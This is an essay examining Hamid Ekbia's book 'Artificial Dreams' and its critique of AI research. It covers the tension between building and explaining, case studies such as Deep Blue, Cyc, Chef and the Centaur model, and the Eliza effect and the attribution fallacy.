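# Hamid Ekbia's "Artificial Dreams": the tension between building, explaining and talking in AI research

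## The book, its author and the AI it examined

*Artificial Dreams: The Quest for Non-Biological Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2008) is Hamid R. Ekbia's critical study of artificial intelligence (AI). Ekbia approached AI from cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. He asked what cognitive scientists had learned about human thought from fifty years of AI. He thought they had learned quite a lot, though not always what AI researchers had meant to teach. Much of his criticism concerns the problems AI researchers created for themselves by trying to build working systems, explain the mind and describe the systems in psychological language all at once.

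Ekbia's preface to *Artificial Dreams* is dated December 2007, a year after the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 summer workshop in New Hampshire where AI got its name. The workshop's organizers worked from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Ekbia credited the field with deep insights into minds and technology, but also accused it of false promises and an enthusiasm he associated with Hollywood. He thought AI was undergoing a revival and therefore needed a critical reassessment. His examples included artificial general intelligence (the attempt to build one system with broad, humanlike abilities), video games, data mining and the Semantic Web, a scheme for labelling web pages so that software could reason about their contents.

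Those examples do not include neural networks that learn from huge collections of data, though one of the book's nine chapters covers their predecessors. Such networks have since come to dominate the field so completely that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to them, according to a column in Communications of the ACM.

### An engineer among cognitive scientists

Ekbia, born in 1955, trained as an electrical engineer in Iran and at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the 1980s, a bleak time for him, a friend gave him *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on minds, music and formal systems. He later took a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University under Hofstadter, whom he credits both with inspiring the original dream and with teaching him to distrust unfounded claims. He also worked with Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing,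 and Rob Kling, who studied how organizations and societies take up computers. Kling and others led him to science studies, which examines how scientists work in practice, including their institutions and their ways of talking. By 2008 he was an associate professor at Indiana.

Ekbia also names two less famous researchers in his acknowledgements. David Leake, who set him on the path to becoming what Ekbia calls a "real" AI person, had edited a volume on case-based reasoning. Robert Port had co-edited *Mind as Motion*, a collection on the dynamical approach to cognition. Ekbia went on to write critical chapters about both approaches, and a last chapter about a program from Hofstadter's own research group. He therefore knew much of this work closely and was judging the work of people who had taught him.

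### Nine approaches

Each chapter examines one approach to AI, and most also examine one or two systems that advocates of the approach presented as proof. Each subtitle links the approach to a thinker whose "dream" it pursues.

| Chapter | Whose dream | The approach in one line |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Turing's computational dream | Thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. |
| Deep Blue | Hobbes' numerical dream | Enough computing speed can match expert thought. |
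| Cyborgs | Haraway's hybrid dream | Control and software matter more than the body, so organism and machine can merge. |
| Cyc | Boole's logical dream | Intelligence needs an enormous stock of explicitly written knowledge. |
| Coach and Chef | Wittgenstein's scruffy dream | People reason from remembered cases more than by formal deduction. |
| Language learning | Hebb's neural dream | Networks of simple, neuron-like units learn by changing the strength of their connections. |
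| Mathematical models | Hume's majestic dream | Cognition is continuous change over time, which equations can describe. |
| Cog | La Mettrie's mechanical dream | Intelligence grows out of a body's dealings with the physical and social world. |
| Copycat | Hofstadter's romantic dream | Making analogies is the core of thought, and a program can model it in a tiny domain. |

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, dates from the late 1950s. It compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an operation that would reduce it. In a 1961 paper, "GPS, a program that simulates human thought", two of its creators, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, presented the software as a theory of how people think.

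Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had far less to do with how people think. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* describes how it reviewed the possible moves and used a rating system to choose among them. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In his chapter *Deep Blue*, Ekbia treats the match as an experiment in AI and cognitive science. The victory by brute force proved that a machine could win without thinking as Kasparov did, but it didn't explain how he thought.

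Doug Lenat launched Cyc in 1984 as a bet on knowledge over speed. Ekbia (2008), in *Cyc*, sets out the original timetable. People would spend the first decade typing in facts by hand, about a million of them by early estimates, which would take two person-centuries of data entry within a $50 million project. From 1994 the system would read and absorb databases by itself, and by about 2001 it would make its own discoveries. In March 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for use as a store of general knowledge, including many facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia.

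Case-based reasoning began as a reaction against the logic that projects like Cyc relied on. Its founders started from the intuition that people learn from experience and store it as cases. In *Coach and Chef*, Ekbia (2008) stresses that this approach moves attention from the form of sentences to their meaning, and from deduction to memory. The chapter is named after two programs. Chef plans a new dish by retrieving a similar recipe and altering it, and Coach works on American football plays.

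Connectionists dropped explicit rules altogether. Ekbia (2008), in *Language Learning*, traces their idea from David Hume's view of mental activity as association, through the neural theories of the 1940s and 1950s, to its revival in 1986 with the book *Parallel Distributed Processing*. One model in the chapter learns the past tense of English verbs. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", then "went" again, so their accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, and the model goes through a similar dip. The model is of scientific interest only because of this resemblance, since a machine that conjugates verbs has no practical use.

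Advocates of the dynamical approach argued that accounts based on symbols and those based on networks both neglected time. They wanted a single mathematical language for brain, body and behaviour, and in *Mathematical Models* Ekbia quotes Scott Kelso, one of the approach's leaders, on this aim. Their stock example is finger-wagging. A person wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up. At a certain pace the fingers switch to a mirror-image movement. The dynamicists explain the switch without symbols or stored rules, by picturing a ball resting in a valley that grows shallower as the fingers speed up, until the ball rolls into a deeper valley next to it.

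Cog was a humanoid robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a head, arms and torso. Its designers meant it to learn by interacting with people. In *Cog*, Ekbia contrasts the robot with classical AI, whose practitioners had treated thinking as abstract, solitary and separate from perception and action. He repeats the designers' terms for the robot but qualifies them, calling Cog "embodied", with a body "or some fraction thereof", and "socialized", though only "in a very minor way".

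Unlike the other chapters, *Cyborgs* has no single showpiece. Ekbia defines cyborgs as hybrids of organism and machine, including both people with mechanical additions and humanlike robots. He aims to help readers distinguish what is possible from science fiction.

Copycat, a program discussed in the last chapter, solves letter puzzles such as what *iijjkk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Ekbia (2008) lists *iijjll*, which treats each doubled letter as a unit, and *iijjkl*, which changes only the final letter, among the program's answers. Both follow a rule of sorts, but most people prefer *iijjll*, and Hofstadter's group wanted to understand the perception behind that preference. Ekbia credits the program with some creativity, "albeit a minute one".

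### What Ekbia means by a dream

In the prologue to *Artificial Dreams*, Ekbia defines a dream as something that motivates inquiry, drives action and invites commitment. It need not be an illusion, though the title may suggest one. He considers AI such a dream, of creating things in the human image, and believes it long predates computers. Religions and myths expressed it first, and early modern philosophers then recast it as a question about whether animals and people are machines. This is why the book's subtitles present Thomas Hobbes, Hume and La Mettrie as patrons of twentieth-century software.

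Hofstadter had used the word "dream" less kindly in his 1985 essay "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", which treats the hope of reducing thought to logic as something to wake up from. Ekbia borrowed the phrase "Boolean dream" in his discussion of Cyc. Provo found it there and applied it to Wikidata and similar projects in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*.

According to the publisher's description, Ekbia's book aims to separate the AI dreams that people have realized, or could realize, from those that exist only in discourse and could never come true. "Discourse" here means the way researchers talk and write about their systems. That goal is hard to square with the prologue's definition of a dream. If a dream is valuable because it stimulates inquiry, then an unrealizable one may still have been worth having, much as alchemists learned some chemistry. The prologue also leaves open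 whether AI as a whole will succeed. Sorting dreams into possible and impossible requires a forecast, and Ekbia's method is better suited to comparing what a project does with what its builders claim for it.

### Judging a project by its bugs

Ekbia calls his method technical-critical practice, adapting a phrase from Philip Agre, an AI researcher turned social scientist who had called in 1997 for a "critical technical practice". It involves analysing how a system works, down to its formal details, and questioning the assumptions that led its builders to make it that way. Ekbia drew freely on science studies but sometimes found the field too far from the technical matters at the heart of AI. He also had a diplomatic reason for engaging with the technical details. Art critics can dissect a painting without seeming to want to abolish art, but scientists tend to hear criticism of one project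 as an attack on science. They are more likely to listen to a critic who clearly understands the code.

Ekbia regards bugs as a normal part of technical work, which consists largely of meeting problems and solving them bit by bit. He quotes a Persian adage that one cannot get into the water without getting one's feet wet. A critic learns more from how the builders respond. They may examine the assumption that produced the problem, or keep it and patch the symptom. They may start with a small domain that they understand and extend it slowly, or leap from a raw intuition to a complicated system. They may also lack design principles, or abandon them along the way. An outsider who only counts failures will miss these differences, because a careful project and a careless one can produce the same number of bugs.

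Ekbia's test can also be applied to Cyc. The project missed its timetable by many years, but that alone would not condemn it. It would matter whether Lenat's team, when the dates slipped, doubted that enough hand-typed facts would enable a machine to start learning for itself, or simply typed more facts.

Ekbia concludes from this that the importance of an AI project depends less on its size or sophistication than on the match between what it does, what it signifies and what its makers claim about both. A system with trivial ambitions may therefore hold more promise than a grand one. This standard is good for detecting hype, but it is lenient towards modest projects. A program that does little can easily meet it if its makers claim little, but meeting it doesn't show that the program's mechanisms would work in a larger world. Copycat, with its 26 letters, benefits most from this leniency,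 and it came from Ekbia's supervisor, Hofstadter. A table in Ekbia's prologue lists approaches whose advocates reduced intelligence to a single ingredient, and it includes every approach in the book except the analogical one. Ekbia presents the table only as a set of salient examples and denies any wish to promote some approaches while debunking others. Still, any partiality is most likely to appear in his treatment of Hofstadter's group.

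### Earlier critics

Ekbia sorts critiques of AI into philosophical, social and reflexive ones, and places his own among the reflexive. The philosophers range from enthusiasts, such as Margaret Boden and Daniel Dennett, to outright opponents. Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, argued that human intelligence rests on bodily skills for getting around in the world, which an isolated mind manipulating symbols cannot capture. John Searle argued that AI systems lack intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something, so the signs they process have no meaning for them. Many AI researchers came to accept parts of Dreyfus's view, and he became more sympathetic to connectionism, while Searle continued to dismiss a major strand of the field.

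Social critics look at AI as a human activity with its own culture. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use plans as one resource while responding to circumstances, whereas classical AI supposed that people act by executing plans. In the book's later edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she turned from the status of humanlike machines to the practices through which people make humans and machines appear similar or different. *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) describes interaction as requiring people to make their actions intelligible to others and responsive to what the others do. By Ekbia's account, AI researchers mostly ignored the social critics, but met the philosophers with incomprehension or outrage and occasionally with cautious reflection.

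Ekbia (2008), in *Epilogue*, defines reflexive criticism as evaluating a field's background assumptions, biases and principles, and tracing how they guide the making of theories and systems. Scientists review each other's papers and repeat each other's experiments, but they usually leave reflexive criticism to outsiders. Ekbia nevertheless had predecessors within AI. Drew McDermott complained in 1976, in "Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity", that his colleagues gave parts of their programs psychological names and then credited the programs with the abilities that the names suggested. Agre (1997), in *Computation and Human Experience*, wanted the field to change its subject matter from cognition, understood as abstract processing in the head, to action, which AI researchers had repeatedly found difficult. Suchman held a similar view, and the front matter of Agre's book lists her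 *Plans and Situated Actions* in the same series.

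## The central argument: three practices that pull AI apart

Ekbia thought the trouble came from trying to do three things at once, which he calls the three practices of AI, whereas McDermott blamed his colleagues' choice of words and Agre blamed their choice of subject. In engineering practice, researchers build precise working systems. In scientific practice, they try to explain the human mind and human behaviour. In discursive practice, they use psychological terms borrowed from the science to describe what the engineers' systems do.

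Ekbia traces the combination to Alan Turing's design for a universal machine. Turing's 1936 paper compared a person calculating on paper to a machine with a finite number of states. It specified the machine exactly and then described it as able to "remember" symbols it had "seen".

### From two aims to a cycle of fashions

Ekbia's argument has six steps, though he doesn't number them himself.

1. AI researchers both build systems and try to explain the mind. Many of them hold that one understands a thing by building it. Jansen's *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) quotes a professional association's definition of AI, which covers "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior and their embodiment in machines".
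2. Engineering and science have different standards of success. An engineer's system has to perform to specification. People also seek truth, follow rules, pursue goals and care about goodness and beauty, so a theory of human behaviour has far more to account for.
3. A gap opens between what the systems do and what they explain. A program can perform a task superbly by means that no person uses.
4. Researchers use psychological language to bridge the gap. They describe machines in words meant for people, and people in words meant for machines. Ekbia quotes Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, who admitted in 1838 that the analogy with the mind had "almost forced" mental terms on him. Babbage kept them because they were convenient.
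5. The language widens the gap. Layers of metaphor and jargon obscure what a program does, and people from different disciplines use "symbol", "representation" and even "intelligence" in different senses. Ekbia blames this for crosstalk, duplicated work and misleading claims.
6. AI therefore moves in cycles of fads and fashions. Researchers rebel against the ruling approach and end up reinforcing some of its assumptions in disguise.

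Few researchers would deny that AI has had both aims, or that the aims call for different tests. The claim that language widens the gap is more contentious, and the prologue offers less evidence for it. Ekbia argues that careless metaphor encourages an uncritical attitude, which then interferes with technical work. This is plausible, since a programmer who names a routine "understand" may stop asking what understanding would require. But showing that this happened requires detailed case studies. The language was also present from the start, rather than arriving later to cover the gap. In his chapter *GPS*, Ekbia writes that AI owes its emergence to talk of computers as "thinking machines".

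The argument implies that a team promising both a useful machine and a theory of mind never has to reconsider its original goal, because it can switch between the two aims. If the machine performs badly, the team can call it an experiment. If it performs well by inhuman means, the team can still count that as progress towards understanding intelligence.

Funders can push AI research towards building working systems rather than explaining the mind. An army that pays for an unmanned combat vehicle wants it to drive well, whether or not its controls resemble a human driver's mind. The epilogue of *Artificial Dreams* includes a picture of such a vehicle, which Ekbia attributes to Boeing and a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and a table of the money that the roboticist Hans Moravec received for military-related projects.

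Funders may also reward grand talk. Technology's Stories describes the promises of AI's first two booms as rarely kept but essential to its funding. This suggests a simpler explanation of the cycles, in which researchers overpromise, results disappoint and funders move their money elsewhere. Ekbia can accept much of this, since he says institutional and economic pressures helped to entrench the pattern. But it is then hard to tell how much of the cycle the three practices explain.

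### What Deep Blue proved

Ekbia judges a project by comparing what it does and signifies with what its makers claim. Deep Blue is a good test case because its achievement was so clear.

Chess programs like Deep Blue rely on minimax search. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip lines that can't affect its choice. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least 1. If a second move allows a reply that leaves it at −2, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies. Ekbia explains both techniques in an appendix, and in the Deep Blue chapter he plots the playing level of chess programs against the amount of searching they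 do.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 was a triumph of engineering, but psychologists learned much less from it. It did show anyone who had hoped to explain thought by building a chess champion that a machine could win without thinking like a human. However, a theory of Kasparov's play would have to explain how he could ignore nearly all the positions that Deep Blue examined, and a program that examines them can't help much with that. Ekbia finds the match scientifically interesting for other reasons, including the role of metaphor in scientific thinking and the influence of cultural and material conditions on results.

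By Ekbia's standard, Deep Blue succeeds as a machine for beating Kasparov but not as a model of how he thought. Its meaning is harder to judge. The Science History Institute describes a strange sacrifice that made Kasparov suspect either human interference or humanlike creativity. His unease contributed to the blunder that lost him the match. Long afterwards, Murray Campbell, one of the computer's engineers, revealed that the move had been a glitch. Kasparov could misread the machine without anyone at IBM making a false claim. Ekbia's standard therefore makes builders responsible for a meaning they only partly control, although an earlier explanation would have helped in this case.

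### Revolutions that fade

Ekbia found similar overstatement in the way one approach to AI succeeded another. Advocates of a new approach would announce that intelligence is nothing but X, or that it has nothing to do with Y. His table of examples includes these three:

| Approach | Intelligence "is nothing but" | Intelligence "has nothing to do with" |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | Speed of computation | Human society |
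| Connectionist | Neuron-like computation | Symbols and rules |
| Neo-robotic | Physical interaction | Representation |

Ekbia argues that none of these dichotomies held up in practice. Deep Blue needed speed, but it also needed a rating system that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin devised from centuries of human chess knowledge. The connectionists' 1986 past-tense network learned without explicit grammatical rules, but its designers first had to code the sounds of verbs into phonetic features by hand. Cog's designers emphasized physical interaction, yet the robot detected faces with a stored template, which is a representation by most definitions.

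The table simplifies its targets. A chess programmer could ignore human society without believing it irrelevant to intelligence, so some entries in the last column look more like omissions than claims.

According to Ekbia, almost all these revolutions shrank into limited reforms that mainstream AI absorbed. Old assumptions then returned under new labels. He compares the rebels to the anarchists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who tried to shock society into change and mostly ended up joining traditional political camps. Meanwhile, mainstream AI moved far from its original goal of understanding human thought.

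### Does building conflict with explaining?

In a passage that Ekbia quotes, Herbert Simon wrote in 1995, "We can stop debating whether AI is science or engineering; it is both." GPS was a good example. Simon and Newell tested it as a theory by comparing the program's steps with what a student said while thinking aloud and solving the same logic problems. Writing a theory as a program also exposes its missing steps, because an incomplete program won't run. Ekbia acknowledges that even Dreyfus credited AI with a certain honesty.

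A running program doesn't confirm a theory of the mind, because many programs can solve the same problem and only a comparison with people can help to choose between them. Newell and Simon made that comparison, whereas Deep Blue's builders could succeed without it. Building and explaining are therefore compatible, but a team with a working program may be tempted to skip the psychology. This conclusion is weaker than Ekbia's language of clashing principles suggests, though it is enough to explain many inflated claims.

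The sociologist Steve Hoffman, who did fieldwork in neighbouring AI labs, reports that assumptions about a boundary between basic and applied science persist even in daily lab work. This boundary differs somewhat from Ekbia's, since basic research may also consist of building things. But Hoffman's finding suggests that researchers can't remove such distinctions just by declaring that AI falls on both sides.

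Ekbia concedes that there is nothing inherently wrong with describing one domain in terms of another, since that is how analogies work, and that analogy may be the core of human thought. He complains that AI researchers often forget how vague their comparisons are. If so, psychological language widens the gap only when people use it carelessly. A researcher could say that a program "remembers" and then specify what it stores, for how long and how this differs from human memory.

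### The revolution that succeeded

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the biggest problem for the claim that AI moves in cycles. Ekbia's table lists connectionism among the revolutions that should have faded, but methods derived from it came to dominate the field. Although his phrase "almost all" leaves room for an exception, this one is the most important development in AI since he wrote.

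Deep learning's practitioners rely on enormous computing power, as Deep Blue's builders did, and on a vast store of human knowledge, which Lenat had always considered essential. A defender of Ekbia might therefore reply that deep learning also revived older ideas. But any successful approach will share something with its predecessors, and if that counts as absorption, hardly any history of AI could refute Ekbia's claim.

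He was more accurate about the drift away from psychology. Engineers can now build a useful language model without a theory of how people understand sentences. The tension between engineering and science largely disappears when they make no claims about the mind, but it returns when someone presents such a model as an account of human thought. On his website, For a Better Future, Ekbia says the book was still relevant a decade after publication because people were again disputing what AI is and where its boundaries lie.

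### Centaur: predicting people without explaining them

Centaur is an attempt to turn the engineers' success into cognitive science. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means training it further on specialized data. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains transcripts of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The team left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained an added set equal to 0.15% of their number. They counted only errors in predicting people's responses, so that the model would learn about behaviour and not the wording of instructions.

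The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. A model's score for each response is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the response the person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), against 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 (about 57%) for specialized cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also beat the cognitive model, 0.51 to 0.61, when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets.

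This is a strong result by the standard of prediction, and the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack told the New York Times it was "pretty impressive" (Zimmer, 2025). But the researchers and their institute claimed more than predictive success. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) titled their preprint *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*. The Nature paper has a more cautious title but still uses that phrase in its text. Helmholtz Munich, the lead researchers' institute, titled its press release *AI that thinks like us*.

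Many cognitive scientists objected. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms, and that Centaur's makers propose none. A theory must also rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could probably learn to reproduce data showing this. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies the disputed assumption, that replicating people's behaviour indicates some similarity to the mechanisms behind it.

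Other critics found behaviour that was not humanlike. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report wildly implausible responses to simple experimental changes. O'Grady (2025), in a news story for *Science*, mentions that the model recalled too many digits and had superhuman reaction times. Such failures matter because a theory of memory, for example, should explain why people can usually repeat back only about seven digits.

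Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a problem with how Centaur was scored. Before each prediction, Centaur received the person's real choices up to that point. Even a crude rule such as "people repeat their last choice" can score well this way, because its mistakes don't carry over into later predictions. The researchers therefore also ran Centaur with its own choices fed back to it. In one task, two options paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. In some runs Centaur never switched to the better option. Llama without the extra training had been worse at prediction, but it adapted more convincingly. In this task Centaur was compared with a simulated learner, so the result alone doesn't prove that it departs from human behaviour.

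A second task did use human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on this task and reported that it explored about as much as people did and had a similar average score (54.12 against 52.78). But when Namazova and colleagues compared long and short games trial by trial, Centaur did not reproduce the human pattern. Psychologists had designed the task to measure that pattern, and a similar average can conceal a difference in it.

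In his defence, Binz told Zimmer about a study in which people predicted the moves of either human players or an artificial opponent. People found the artificial opponent harder to predict, and so did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about the artificial opponent. Binz took this as evidence that Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. It may have, but the percentages don't show what it picked up.

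A small case study in the Nature paper is a better answer to the critics. People had chosen between two products using four expert ratings. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the explanation that they counted the positive ratings and consulted the most reliable expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Among the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had not, the researchers found that people had sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7.

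The revised formula fits the data about as well as Centaur does, and psychologists can read it, dispute it and test it on other decisions. The data came from fewer than 100 participants, so the formula may fail those tests. But the team used a system they couldn't fully explain to find a possible explanation of human choices, without needing to claim that the system thinks like us.

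## How language hides the gap: the Eliza effect and the attribution fallacy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published his chatbot Eliza in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method of reflecting a client's statements back. *EP 2.2: The Eliza Effect* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) reproduces its most famous conversation. The user types that her boyfriend made her come there, and Eliza prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When she mentions her mother, it prints a request to hear more about her family.

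Eliza looked for keywords, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and put the result into a ready-made pattern. One rule connected "mother" with "family", but the program had no other information about mothers. Its role as a therapist hid this lack of knowledge. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a therapist says "Tell me about boats", the client doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

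The Eliza effect takes its name from such reactions. It is the tendency to read more understanding into a program's output than the program has. Greatly exaggerated stories about Eliza then spread, and according to *If software is narrative* they shaped later controversies about AI.

Hofstadter was more worried about people who only read about programs. His essay "The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers" discusses a program that supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) quotes his objection that anyone who reads that description tacitly accepts that the program is dealing with heat, water, metal and pipes, when it had no concepts and no permanent knowledge of anything. *CCM* reproduces a passage in which Hofstadter complains that a writer on computer creativity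 credited ACME, a fairly simple analogy program, with almost uncanny understanding. ACME's reported analogies included one about alleged terrorists in Nicaragua, Hungary and Israel. Hofstadter makes a similar point about a program that wrote fiction. Moson, in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, quotes him as saying that words like "woman" and "throat" could persuade a naive reader that the computer was handling the same concepts as a bestselling novelist.

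### The power to mislead and the readiness to be misled

Ekbia broadened this argument. His examples of the effect include a visit to the zoo, a computer-generated painting and a computer's imitation of a Chopin mazurka. Because the examples are so varied, he speaks of a Generalized Eliza Effect, the often exaggerated power of AI systems to delude a casual observer. He calls its flip side the attribution fallacy, which is people's readiness to accept uncritically the suggestion that a program is handling real-world situations. In one of his examples, a program is said to explain the failure of a shuttle launch, and people assume that its model of the launch is much like theirs.

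The Eliza effect is a property of the system and its presentation, while the attribution fallacy is an error the audience makes. An article about the shuttle program may be misleading no matter who reads it, but a reader who asks exactly what input the program received has not committed the fallacy. Researchers can weaken the effect by printing that input.

Later summaries of Ekbia's work broaden the attribution fallacy to cover any tendency to credit artifacts with too much intelligence, as people do with pets and toys. His prologue defines it more narrowly, as a mistake about the situation a program is dealing with. Kasparov's suspicion that Deep Blue had played a creative, humanlike move fits only the broad definition, because he was right that the computer was dealing with a chess position. Someone who thought the shuttle program rather stupid could still commit the narrow fallacy by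 assuming that it was reasoning about a shuttle. The narrow definition is easier to apply because a critic can compare the program's input with what readers imagine, without first settling how much intelligence the program has.

### How Chef seems to know about food

Ekbia also lists a cooking session among the scenes that produce the Eliza effect. Chef, the recipe planner in his chapter on case-based reasoning, is a good example, although the analysis here is not his.

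Kristian Hammond built Chef in the 1980s to plan Szechwan dishes. Given a request for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, the program retrieved a recipe for beef with green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. It then simulated the new recipe, using rules about what each step does to each ingredient. By these rules, beef gives off liquid as it fries and the liquid makes the broccoli soggy. Chef traced the fault through the rules and changed the recipe to fry the two separately. It also stored the result so it could avoid the problem in later recipes.

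That description is accurate, but it uses Chef's vocabulary. In the program, "broccoli" is a symbol with a few properties attached, and "soggy" is a value that a rule can give to one of them. A reader who has eaten soggy broccoli supplies the rest of the meaning, including why sogginess is a flaw. Such a reader may expect Chef to notice a burning pan, although the program does no actual cooking and cannot perceive anything.

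McDermott had proposed a remedy for this in 1976. A programmer who has called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands. If Hammond had renamed all of Chef's symbols this way, the program would have produced the same plans, but no one reading that G0034 had given G0051 the value G0007 would have connected it with cooking.

The renaming test has limits, because a system can have knowledge without meaningful labels. Nerve cells don't carry labels either. The test should consider how much structure remains without the names. Chef retained some, since its rule about liquid is roughly true of real woks and a cook could follow the corrected recipe. Hammond could fairly say that Chef planned recipes, but saying that it knew about food would imply much more.

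### What Pratt found in Cyc

Cyc's world was large. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), its staff had by then spent 600 person-years entering some 1.5 million assertions, such as that water is wet and that dead people stay dead. Lenat told the magazine that Cyc would "underlie almost all applications that people run on computers".

Lenat (1995) had explained why computers needed such knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. People can tell because they know something about police and demonstrations. Lenat argued that word statistics could not resolve such ambiguities, though language models trained on text have since learned to resolve them without Cyc's hand-typed facts.

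Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc. After a short session in 1994, he concluded that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. He told Stanford Magazine that Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but not the fact that people die without food. The online post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001) summarizes more of Pratt's report. Cyc had an entry for bread as food but nothing to rule out bread as a drink, and it had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. Pratt had brought a list of questions but asked few of them because they were so obviously beyond the system.

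Finney's and Pratt's accounts are compatible, though they seem to conflict. By Finney's account, Cyc did have the fact that people can die of starvation. It also had the fact that a lack of food causes hunger, but nothing connected hunger with starvation, so it may have been unable to infer that a lack of food can cause death. An English speaker who read both entries would make the connection without noticing, and would probably assume that Cyc could make it too. A program can therefore produce the Eliza effect without being limited to a tiny world. People assume that anyone who knows one fact also knows the obvious related facts, and with Cyc this was often untrue.

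Cyc's treatment of causes is an even clearer case of a name that overstates what a program represents. *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (Copeland, 1997) describes how Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha represented "X causes Y" as "if X then Y" with the label "causal" attached. In the logic they used, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Suppose that Freddie's fork has squashed a french fry. Since the fry is squashed, "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry is squashed" is true, whether or not Dan stepped on it. Feet can squash fries too, so nothing in the representation stops someone from labelling the statement "causal", even though the fork squashed the fry.

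A label can still be useful if the program treats labelled statements differently, and Guha tried to use this one to solve a well-known puzzle. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. Logic alone allows two outcomes. Either the gun stayed loaded and Freda died, or the gun somehow became unloaded and she survived. Guha's method selects the outcome with the fewest changes for which the system has no causal statement. Cyc has a causal statement about loaded guns killing people, so it selects Freda's death. But as Copeland pointed out, this works only if Cyc lacks the common-sense fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun. If that fact is added, both changes have a possible cause, and the method can no longer decide between the two outcomes.

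Copeland criticized a 1990 design, and Pratt saw Cyc when it had about a third of the assertions it had by 2002. Cyc also did well in a 1998 Pentagon test, in which each team entered 300 pages of data into its system and the system then had to answer complicated strategic questions. According to the company, Cyc outscored a dozen rivals combined. Finney thought this result was consistent with Pratt's, because Cyc's staff had spent years practising how to enter facts and query them, and the test had little to do with common sense.

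Outsiders have found Cyc hard to evaluate. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explains that Cyc has no specific task to be tested on, and that nobody has a representative sample of common sense to measure its coverage against. He reports that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as a very elaborate failure, but adds that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had funded it for 30 years. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts its final size at 30 million rules and its cost at $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

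### Why researchers let the effect stand

Ekbia blames the deception mainly on researchers and authors who do nothing to stop it. He complains that few of them print a warning that "Entities in models appear to be much more complex than they really are." He thinks they have too much invested in their projects and, being human, partly fall for the effect themselves. They are also under opposing pressures from science and engineering.

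The last reason connects the Eliza effect to Ekbia's argument about AI's conflicting practices. A builder has to simplify the world enough for a program to run, but also has to present the program as a contribution to the study of planning or memory in general to make it scientifically interesting. A symbol named "broccoli" helps with both because the program can process it as a simple symbol while readers associate it with what they know about broccoli.

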